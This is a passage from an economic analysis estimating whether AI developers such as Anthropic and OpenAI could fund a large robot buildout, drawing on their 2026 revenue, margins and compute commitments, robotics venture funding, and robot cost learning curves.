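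AI is nevertheless spreading well beyond programming. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in 2026, and one in five said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. The result doesn't show how much work they gave to AI or what anyone paid for it. A worker might use a $20 subscription to tidy up a slide deck, which replaces some human labour but adds little to an AI developer's revenue.

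Some AI revenue doesn't come from automated work. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". A developer could spend advertising revenue on robots too, but its growth is weak evidence of how much of the wage bill AI has taken over. The same is true of revenue from subscriptions that people buy for advice or entertainment.

Coding revenue is good evidence that employers will pay quickly and generously once AI does a job well, but poor evidence of when AI will do other jobs well. Extending the trend to $2 trillion assumes that another large market opens before programming revenue levels off. Extending it to $20 trillion assumes that this keeps happening until no remote work is left to automate.

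### Enough chips for $2 trillion?

Developers can't sell more work than their chips can run. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones. It based the estimate on the supply of the fast memory that the chips need.

An agent can work all 8,760 hours of the year. To bring in $2 trillion a year, 171 million agents would each have to earn about $1.30 an hour, or 33 million about $7. At Amodei's price of 20% of the human wage, an agent that replaced a $30-an-hour worker would earn $6 an hour. The chips that exist by the end of 2027 could be enough for $2 trillion if the agents work about as fast as people and customers can keep most of them busy day and night.

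Reaching $20 trillion in revenue doesn't look realistic without many more chips or much more efficient models. With the same chips, every agent would have to earn $13 to $69 an hour around the clock.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they need part of that to train new models. If the leading developers could run agents on 30% of the world's AI chips, each agent would have to earn about $4.50 to $23 an hour for them to bring in $2 trillion in total.

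A small share leaves developers room to grow. Computing capacity has recently increased about 2.6-fold in a year, and developers' revenue can grow faster than that if they use a larger share of the world's chips or earn more from each one. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip. That figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, and he expected no dramatic increase. But OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled their revenue in 2025, so they have probably been using a larger share of the chips, earning more from each one, or both.

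Neither a developer's share of the world's chips nor its revenue per chip can grow forever. A developer with 25% of the chips can at most quadruple its share, and revenue per chip depends on what customers will pay. Once both level off, revenue can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If that supply kept growing 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $2 trillion in revenue in the autumn of 2029, provided they could afford their share of the chips.

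## How much revenue is left after the cost of computing

Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026 on computing. After its other costs, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, it had about 15 cents left. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. The share of revenue left after costs, which is m in the funding identity, was therefore about 15% at Anthropic and far below zero at OpenAI.

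### Anthropic's third quarter

The table breaks down the quarter using the unaudited results that Rijo quotes from Anthropic's amended filing of November 2, 2026, and the computing bill from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The two amounts marked "about" are calculated from the adjusted margin explained below.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $100 |
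| Computing and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | $58 |
| Donation matching | $2.0 billion | $12 |
| Stock-based pay | about $1.1 billion | $7 |
| Everything else | about $4.6 billion | $27 |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $3 |

Total operating expenses were $17.5 billion. "Everything else" covers salaries, marketing and the cut that cloud providers take when they sell Claude.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charge, neither of which took cash out of the company. Without those two expenses, the loss becomes a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The adjusted margin is the better guide to how much cash is available for robots, because paying staff in shares reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company but doesn't use up its cash.

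The adjusted margin had been 19% a quarter earlier. Revenue then rose by $5.4 billion and the computing bill by about $4.3 billion, so computing used about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. About half of the third-quarter computing bill, $5.0 billion, went to expensive short-term contracts. If multi-year contracts had supplied the same capacity for $3.5 billion (an illustrative discount), the adjusted margin would have been about 24%.

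The net loss looks much worse, at $23.3 billion. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares become more valuable, so does the right to exchange, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss because it owes the shares. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts this charge at $94 billion for the first nine months of the year, nearly three times revenue. The charge took no money out of the company, and Mowshowitz points out that the notes have in effect already turned into shares.

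Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash between January and September, although it reported an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the same months. About $5.4 billion of the gap comes from costs that the adjusted figures leave out, mainly stock-based pay and donations. The rest probably comes from interest, customers who pay in advance, and similar items.

Anthropic also spent very little on equipment because it rented most of its computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found capital spending of $482 million in the first half of the year. Operations brought in roughly $2.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $11 billion a year at that rate. That surplus may shrink because Anthropic is starting to buy chips for data centres that other companies run, and Tully estimates that chips and related gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost.

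### OpenAI's quarter

OpenAI's figures come from press reports about what it told investors. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay and isn't the same as cash spent.

OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from -150% in the second quarter to -109% in the third, but it lost more money because revenue rose by about $3.3 billion while costs rose by about $4.1 billion. To break even at third-quarter costs, it would need about $84 billion a year in revenue, compared with its run rate of about $50 billion.

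Comparing the two margins is slightly unfair to OpenAI because the companies count cloud sales differently. If Anthropic's method added $5 billion to OpenAI's quarterly revenue, in line with the $20 billion gap between its two annualized figures, OpenAI's margin would be about -73%, though its loss in dollars would be the same.

Together the two companies took in $27 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of about $8.4 billion, so they had no combined surplus to put into robots.

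### Serving customers and building the next model

Much of the spending goes to developing models that aren't on sale yet. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on research and development. The $9.7 billion presumably includes researchers' pay. Kahn describes it as computing and infrastructure, which can't be quite right, because by Sacra's figures the whole computing bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion.

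A serving cost of $2.4 billion on first-half revenue of $16.3 billion implies a gross margin of about 85%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. Before the filing came out, PitchBook (2026) had used data on computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. The two figures probably differ in which computing is counted as serving customers, and a company has some freedom in deciding that. If 85% is even roughly right, selling access to an existing model is very profitable.

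Anthropic could in principle stop developing models and keep selling the ones it has. Without the $9.7 billion it spent on development, its first-half operating loss of $0.7 billion would have been a profit of $9.0 billion, or 55% of revenue. At that rate, it would have had $18 billion a year to spend on robots.

Anthropic probably couldn't do this for long. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, rivals would soon sell the same abilities for a fraction of the price. Anthropic would also still owe money for many of the chips its researchers had stopped using, though it could use them to serve customers instead.

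Anthropic also doesn't seem to want to spend less on research computing. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If AI makes research more productive, each dollar spent on research computing becomes worth more, and robots have to offer a better return to compete for that money.

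If all the developers agreed to slow down, a company could cut research without falling behind. Mowshowitz understands Anthropic's position to be that a slowdown would have to be industry-wide. So a developer could redirect its large development budget, but only if it no longer feared its competitors or was willing to give up its lead.

### Bills that Anthropic has already agreed to pay

As of November 10, 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion on future computing, including leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

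In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. The table shows the revenue it would need to keep that ratio. The last column is illustrative and treats each committed payment as a computing cost in the year it falls due.

| Period | Committed payments per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $122 billion |
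| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $202 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $52 billion |

To reach $122 billion in the first period, the run rate would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year from October's $81 billion, close to the two companies' recent pace. The later rows are minimums, since Anthropic will surely sign more contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that the table of obligations already leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of additional Google computing for 2028 to 2031.

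Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110.0 billion. Its minimum with Microsoft is $44.9 billion, although it can cancel any part that Microsoft hasn't delivered. In October, Tully found that 70% of $630 billion in infrastructure contracts was non-cancellable.

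These terms make the surplus very sensitive to revenue. Suppose Anthropic's committed payments are $71 billion next year and its other cash costs stay at their third-quarter level, about $18 billion a year. Revenue of $122 billion would leave a surplus of $33 billion. Revenue of $100 billion, 18% less, would cut the surplus by two-thirds, to $11 billion. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, Anthropic would be $8 billion short before spending anything on robots.

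Customers have promised to pay Anthropic much less than it has promised to pay its suppliers. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded on September 30, about a fifth of the payments it had to make over the following year. Most customers pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic has some protection if revenue grows slowly. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay its bills even in a bad year. Its contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Investors had also feared larger commitments. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127%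 revenue surge* (2026) quotes a PitchBook analyst whose estimate of Anthropic's value would fall if it spent more than $600 billion before 2031 without enough revenue to match. Anthropic has committed about three-quarters of that amount.

### Would margins widen at $2 trillion?

At Anthropic's third-quarter margin of 15%, developers with $2 trillion in annual revenue would have $300 billion left before tax. Investing $300 billion a year in robots, as in the earlier illustration, would use all of it. Investing 5% of revenue would use a third.

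There are good reasons to expect a higher margin. A developer can sell the same model to more customers, so the cost of training it needn't rise in line with sales. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Nolan reports that the company also expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity on its own dedicated infrastructure. Futurum Group describes an earlier projection, from material meant to attract investors, in which gross margins rose from about 50% to 77% by 2028 on revenue of $70 billion. Anthropic's run rate has already passed $70 billion.

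If developers at that scale spent 15% of revenue on serving customers, 25% on new models and 20% on everything else, they would keep 40%, or $800 billion a year. Microsoft and Google show that software companies can be both very large and very profitable.

Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, so its earlier rise can't simply be projected forward. A developer that grows faster than it planned has to rent chips at whatever price the owners ask. Price competition could also force developers to pass most of the savings from better software on to customers. Longer tasks use more computing per customer, as Sacra points out, so serving costs may not keep falling relative to revenue.

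Development costs may keep rising. The leading companies have treated extra revenue as a reason to train bigger models, and each has to consider how its rivals will spend theirs. If one developer with $2 trillion in revenue spends $500 billion a year on research, a rival spending $50 billion can hardly expect to keep up.

Growth also uses up cash once developers buy their own chips. Suppose a developer needs $1 of equipment for each dollar of yearly revenue, and the equipment lasts five years. To grow from $100 billion to $240 billion in a year, it must buy $140 billion of new equipment and replace $20 billion of old, which together equal 160% of its starting revenue. To grow from $2 trillion to $2.4 trillion, it must buy $800 billion of equipment, including replacements, or 40% of its starting revenue. Its operating margin could look healthy in both years, because accountants spread the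 cost of equipment over its life.

Margins will probably widen, but mainly after growth slows. This weakens the claim that AI revenue can fund robots, because outside money helps robots most in the first few years, when AI developers are likely to be growing fast and spending nearly all their revenue on computing.

### Where the computing money goes

Anthropic's spending on computing is revenue for its suppliers. Sean calculates that if the contracts' minimum payments were spread evenly over time, Google would receive about $16.5 billion a year from Anthropic, Amazon $11.0 billion and Microsoft $6.7 billion. SpaceX would receive $15 billion a year for as long as its contract lasted.

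Cloud companies pass much of this money on to their suppliers. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so a large part ends up with chip designers such as NVIDIA and Broadcom, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and memory makers such as Micron.

Power suppliers get a relatively small share of spending on computing. 22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's deals that the company's computing capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. Running 30 gigawatts all year at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $16 billion, which is about 13% of the $117 billion a year that Anthropic has already committed for the years before then.

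Some of these suppliers could fund robots themselves. Amazon could use them in its warehouses, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has long promoted humanoid assistants. The funding identity leaves out such spending because it counts only the money developers keep. A forecaster who looked only at Anthropic and OpenAI could conclude that AI revenue was funding no robots, even if NVIDIA or Google was paying for them with money that came from the same customers.

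Suppliers can't freely spend all the revenue they receive. Amazon has to build the capacity Anthropic has ordered before it gets paid, and chip makers need new factories to keep up with orders. Suppliers could put only the profit left after this investment into robots, and they too can instead earn good returns by building more of what AI developers are waiting to buy.

Some of the money AI companies spend on computing also comes from their suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and a TSMC subsidiary had bought about $26.0 billion of its shares, in a private sale alongside its stock market listing. That is more than the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of the year. Its funding round in May had included $15 billion from large cloud companies, according to GIC, one of its investors. When suppliers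 buy shares in a customer and the customer spends the money on their products, their sales rise without any office work being automated. Counting both the suppliers' investment and Anthropic's payments as money that could go into robots would count the same dollars twice.

### Cash raised and cash earned

Anthropic has far more cash than it has earned. The public offering brought it about $91.6 billion, on top of the $26.0 billion from suppliers, before fees. That is nearly 18 times the cash its operations produced in the first nine months of 2026.

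Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The new money brings the total to roughly $250 billion, enough to cover three and a half years of payments at next year's level. Almost all of it came from investors. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised before the listing, and Anthropic had spent very little of that.

Anthropic could put $25 billion of its $250 billion into robots now if its board agreed, without first automating any more office work. The $25 billion would be about ten times its adjusted profit for the third quarter. But it holds the money to reassure suppliers that it can pay them, and the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 is considerably more than it has in the bank. Shareholders who invested in an AI company might also question spending on robot factories.

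OpenAI has less money to spare. It is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If its adjusted losses continue at the third-quarter rate, they will total about $44 billion a year, and new investors' money will have to cover most of that before it can pay for robots.

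## What goes into robots now and what a buildout would cost

Robotics companies are on course to raise about $61 billion from investors in 2026, and very little of it seems to come from selling AI. Venture capital funds most robotics start-ups, and Tesla pays for its humanoid robots mainly with money from cars. If AI developers earned $3 trillion a year and put a tenth of it into robots, they would spend $300 billion a year, about five times that $61 billion.

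### Who pays for robots now

Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and wants to make a million a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, expects reaching that rate to take at least a year, perhaps somewhat longer, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that Tesla expects capital spending of more than $20 billion in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of more than $25 billion. It had spent $13 billion by the end of September. The total includes Optimus production lines, data centres, the Cybercab robotaxi and a chip factory that Tesla is building with SpaceX. Tesla doesn't seem to publish a separate figure for Optimus, which could be a small part of the total.

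An investment manager quoted by 财联社 asked whether Tesla had only moved spending to later quarters or was well behind schedule on Optimus and the robotaxis. Tesla has missed a robot target before. Activant Capital reports that the company planned to make about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and shipped about 150. But Lambert also found that Tesla owed $3.7 billion for equipment and construction at the end of September, $1 billion more than in June, so some of the apparent slowdown comes from bills it hasn't paid yet.

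Tesla plans to cover most of its capital spending with cash from its operations. Cars brought in $20.6 billion of its $28.0 billion revenue in the third quarter, and *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) describes them as the basis of its revenue and cash flow. Tesla also earns some revenue from AI, since 1.74 million drivers subscribe to its driving software. The funding identity excludes that revenue because it covers only remote work, not driving.

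Other large technology companies have disclosed less, and none of them seems to publish a robotics budget. Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a start-up developing AI for humanoids that do household chores and other physical work, according to *The next AI frontier* (Sabharwal, 2026). Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots. It also acquired technology from the start-up Covariant, and OpenAI invested in Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for controlling robots, according to Synaptic's overview of the robotics market. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) lists CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, among the backers of Physical Intelligence's $600 million funding round in November 2025.

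Meta earns its money mostly from advertising, and Amazon from shopping and cloud computing. OpenAI's investment in robots comes closest to being funded by AI revenue, because OpenAI is an AI developer. But OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so its investors are in effect paying for the robots.

### Start-ups and their investors

Estimates of venture funding for robotics in 2025 vary a lot, presumably because they include different companies. CB Insights counted a record $40.7 billion, or 9% of all venture funding. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* put the total at $27.6 billion, and Activant Capital put it at $23.2 billion.

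Funding has grown quickly since then. The venture capital firm F-Prime reports in *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) that investment rose from $22.1 billion in 2025 to $50.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it expects $60.7 billion for the whole year (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*).

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, raised $16 billion of the total forecast for 2026 in a single round. Without that round, the forecast would be $44.7 billion, still twice the 2025 total. But much of the remaining money is going to defence companies and other makers of autonomous vehicles. Driverless taxis and military drones can't assemble robots, so the amount going into machines that could support a robot buildout is a good deal smaller than the full forecast.

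Activant Capital calculates that the five most valuable Western start-ups making humanoids or robot AI models had raised about $4.6 billion and put fewer than 400 robots to work, which comes to almost $12 million a robot. Most of that money presumably went on engineers, data and software. Factory owners buy far more robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values the world's industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion.

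AI computing attracts much more money than robots do. In the third quarter of 2026, robotics start-ups worldwide raised $9.9 billion, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to Crunchbase data in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on computing in the same three months. At that rate, Anthropic would spend as much on computing in about five months as the world's factories spent on robot installations in their record year.

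Venture investors also put more money into AI than into robotics. CB Insights counted $226 billion in venture funding for AI companies in 2025, more than five times its total for robotics, although some companies may belong in both groups. CB Insights found that AI received 48% of all venture funding, while OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts the share at 61%.

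AI sales may nevertheless be helping robot makers indirectly, by encouraging other investors to fund them. Activant Capital thinks the case for investing in general-purpose robots rests heavily on an analogy with language models. Investors who watched OpenAI and Anthropic grow hope that robot models will improve in the same way, and are willing to fund the attempt.

AI revenue could also reach robots through data centres. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has announced a venture called Roze AI that would reportedly use robots to build them. If Roze succeeds, AI developers will help pay for robots whenever they pay for computing. They would record this spending as a computing cost, which lowers m in the funding identity, even though some of the money went to robots.

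### What a billion robots would cost

At today's prices, a very large buildout would be unaffordable. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that a humanoid costs about $100,000, so a billion would cost about $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year.

He expects robots to become much cheaper as factories make more of them. The cost of solar power has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of production. Estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, so he uses 20% as a reasonable middle value. If Q is the number of robots made in a year, and the industry starts at 10,000 a year, then:

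**Cost per robot = $100,000 × 0.8^d, where d = log₂(Q/10,000)**

Here d is the number of times output has doubled. Ten doublings raise output about a thousandfold, to 10 million robots a year, and lower the cost to roughly $11,000 per robot, or about $110 billion for all 10 million. Todd rounds the cost per robot to $10,000, which he compares with the cost of making a car.

At 10 million robots a year, each robot costs $10,000. Reaching a billion a year takes nearly seven more doublings of annual production, which would lower the cost to about $2,500 a robot. A billion robots a year would then cost about $2.5 trillion, compared with $10 trillion at $10,000 each.

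Todd estimates a similar price from the amount of material in a robot. A humanoid needs about a tenth as much material as a car, so it might eventually cost $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts needed for fine movements stay hard to make.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. The table applies the same formula to other values in his range. All amounts are illustrative.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost at 10 million a year | Cost at 1 billion a year | Yearly bill for 1 billion |
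|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | $43,000 | $43 trillion |
| 10% | $35,000 | $17,000 | $17 trillion |
| 20% | $11,000 | $2,500 | $2.5 trillion |
| 40% | $600 | $21 | $21 billion |

The bottom row is unrealistic because $21 wouldn't pay for the metal in a robot. The top row is plausible, and at 5% a billion robots a year would cost more than a third of the world's current annual output.

Forethought collected similar estimates for other sectors. For the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve, which is very close to the 20% rule. The investment firm ARK Invest is far more optimistic about robots, estimating that their costs halve with every doubling, but Forethought points out that ARK doesn't provide the raw data. The 20% figure seems a fair guess, though nobody has made enough humanoids to test it.

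The starting point of 10,000 robots a year also looks out of date. Figure says it can now make one robot an hour, or 8,760 a year if production never stops. If the whole industry already makes 40,000 a year and they still cost $100,000 each, then two of the ten doublings have passed without lowering the price, and robots would cost about $17,000 each at 10 million a year.

### The cost of getting there

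The early robots are expensive, but there aren't many of them. If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, the first five years would produce 310,000 robots for about $16 billion in total. By the sixth year, each robot would cost about $33,000. Output would reach 10 million a year in the eleventh year, and all the robots made through that year would cost about $290 billion. Anthropic could pay for the first five years with a small part of the roughly $250 billion it has raised and still holds, if it didn't need that money for computing.

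Those totals cover only the making of robots that already work. Developing them costs extra, and that money can easily be lost, as it was with driverless cars. Activant Capital lists more than $10 billion of operating losses at General Motors' Cruise, a $2.7 billion write-down at Ford when Argo AI closed, and $2.5 billion that Uber spent before selling its self-driving unit. Waymo got the technology to work, but it took more than a decade. A developer with $100 billion a year to invest in robots could absorb losses of this size. They are much harder to absorb now, because the developers have no such surplus and nobody knows which robot company will succeed as Waymo did.

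Doubling every year would also be unusually fast. Forethought cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as products whose numbers doubled about every two years. At that pace, going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million would take 20 years.

Like Shulman, Todd estimates that converted car factories could make roughly a billion robots a year, even though he assumes the conversion would waste half their capacity. He thinks reaching that output might take less than five years. If carmakers can't convert their factories, reaching a billion a year would take about 17 years even with output doubling annually. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than historical experience suggests. Where the speedup falls in that range determines whether the buildout finishes in the 2030s or has barely started by then.

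### Paying for the factories

Forethought used data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis to compare the value American manufacturers produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The published note has "bn" after both numbers, but this must be a mistake, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the US economy, which was then worth about $26 trillion.

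Dividing one number by the other gives about $2.08 of factories and equipment for each dollar of value added in a year, meaning the value a manufacturer adds to the parts and materials it buys. A company that only assembles other companies' motors and sensors would need much less than $2.08 for each dollar of sales, but its suppliers would need new factories too, and so would their suppliers. $2.08 is a sensible starting point for a buildout too big for existing factories anywhere in the supply chain.

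At that ratio, making 10 million robots a year at $11,000 each would require about $230 billion of factories, and making a billion a year at $2,500 each would require about $5 trillion. These estimates assume that factories get cheaper along with the robots they make. If robot prices fell while machine tool prices stayed the same, the factories would cost more.

The buildout could also cost less. Forethought thinks highly capable AI running the factories might make them two to four times as productive, which would reduce the $2.08 to between 50 cents and $1. Converting car factories would also save money. These savings are plausible, but they depend on AI being very good at running factories before most of the robots exist.

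### Three funding cases

The table uses the funding identity to calculate how many robots could be funded under three illustrative sets of values, at $30,000 per robot. The last column assumes that developers have to pay for new factories, so of every $3.08 they invest, $2.08 goes into factories and $1 into a year's worth of robots.

| Case | Developers' yearly revenue | Left after costs (m) | Share of that for robots (r) | Money for robots | Robots a year from existing factories | Robots in the first year with new factories |
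|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2 trillion | 20% | 25% | $100 billion | 3.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Middle | $3 trillion | 20% | 50% | $300 billion | 10 million | 3.3 million |
| High | $20 trillion | 50% | 50% | $5 trillion | 167 million | 54 million |

Building new factories cuts the first year's robot output by about two-thirds and delays it by a year or two. The reduction shrinks as the factories keep running, and over five years of production the middle case would average about 7 million robots a year. These counts are slightly too low because the $30,000 price already includes a little of the cost of a factory.

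Even the low case would greatly change the robot industry. Activant Capital expects the whole robotics market to be worth about $153 billion in 2030, or $259 billion if everything goes well. The low case would provide two-thirds of the $153 billion, and the middle case would provide more than $259 billion. The world has about 5 million industrial robots today, and the middle case would add twice that number in a year.

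The change would be smaller for the world's workers. If a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, as in the earlier illustration, the 3.3 million robots in the low case could do the work of roughly 14 million people, or about 3% of the world's 450 million manufacturing workers. The middle case would cover about 9%. A few years of purchases at either level would cover a much larger share, but a single year's purchases wouldn't come close to automating physical work.

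The low case is the most plausible. It requires $2 trillion in revenue, which the two leading developers would reach at the end of 2029 if they kept up their recent pace, and a margin slightly above Anthropic's adjusted 15%. The middle case uses Amodei's $3 trillion figure, though developers might not receive all of it. Both cases would require fewer robots than the 15 million a year at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030.

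The high case is an implausible forecast for the early years of a buildout. Developers would have to collect as much as employers now pay for all remote work and keep half of it. They would then have $5 trillion a year for robots, more than the $3.9 trillion the US invests in all its buildings, equipment and other physical capital. They would run into the shortages Binder describes long before spending it all.

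Developers' current revenue would pay for very little. Anthropic has a run rate of $81 billion and an adjusted margin of 15%. If a quarter of that surplus went to robots, F would be about $3 billion a year, a twentieth of what investors are putting into robotics in 2026. That would buy 100,000 robots at $30,000 each, or 30,000 at Todd's estimate of $100,000 each. OpenAI would add nothing, because it has no surplus.

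### What changes the number of robots most

The high case gives 50 times as many robots as the low one. Revenue accounts for a factor of 10, the margin for 2.5 and the share spent on robots for 2. This breakdown partly reflects the choice of cases, because the high case uses an extreme value for revenue and a fairly ordinary one for r. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the middle case.

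| Change to the middle case | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 million |
| Revenue of $2 trillion | 6.7 million |
| Revenue of $20 trillion | 67 million |
| 15% of revenue left after costs | 7.5 million |
| 50% of revenue left after costs | 25 million |
| 5% of the surplus goes to robots | 1 million |
| Robots cost $100,000 | 3 million |
| Robots cost $11,000 | 27 million |

Revenue could raise the number of robots bought each year more than any other factor, but only if it grows far beyond what is likely in the next few years. The price of robots matters nearly as much as the margin and the share spent on robots combined, and it could change sooner. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of production, $300 billion a year would eventually buy about 45 million robots at $6,700 each, instead of 10 million at $30,000. Tesla and Chinese manufacturers could bring costs down without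 AI developers' help, although cheaper robots would also attract other buyers.

The share of AI revenue spent on robots is close to zero now and could fall to zero, so it could lower the estimate of robot funding more than any other factor. Developers can earn more by buying chips, as the earlier estimates of payback times suggested, and they may be able to profit from robots without owning any.

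Todd estimates that a $10,000 robot running nonstop for three years costs about 40 cents an hour, and that maintenance roughly doubles that. Electricity adds about three cents. The AI that controls the robot might initially cost as much as $10 an hour, more than ten times everything else combined. At that price, the AI for 10 million robots working around the clock would cost $876 billion a year, nearly three times what developers spend on robots in the middle case. AI developers could collect much of this money while carmakers and warehouse owners paid for the hardware.

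That business might not last long. Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would make the AI's cost negligible within six years. He also based the $10 on the price of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and AI has become much cheaper since. But large technology companies already seem to prefer this side of the market. Synaptic finds that they are building the underlying technology for robots and leaving complete machines to others.

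A developer might still pay for some early robots to create customers for its software, much as console makers have sold consoles cheaply to sell more games. It would need enough robots to prove that the software worked and to collect data to improve it. Tens of thousands might be enough, at a cost of a few billion dollars, and other companies could buy the millions that followed.
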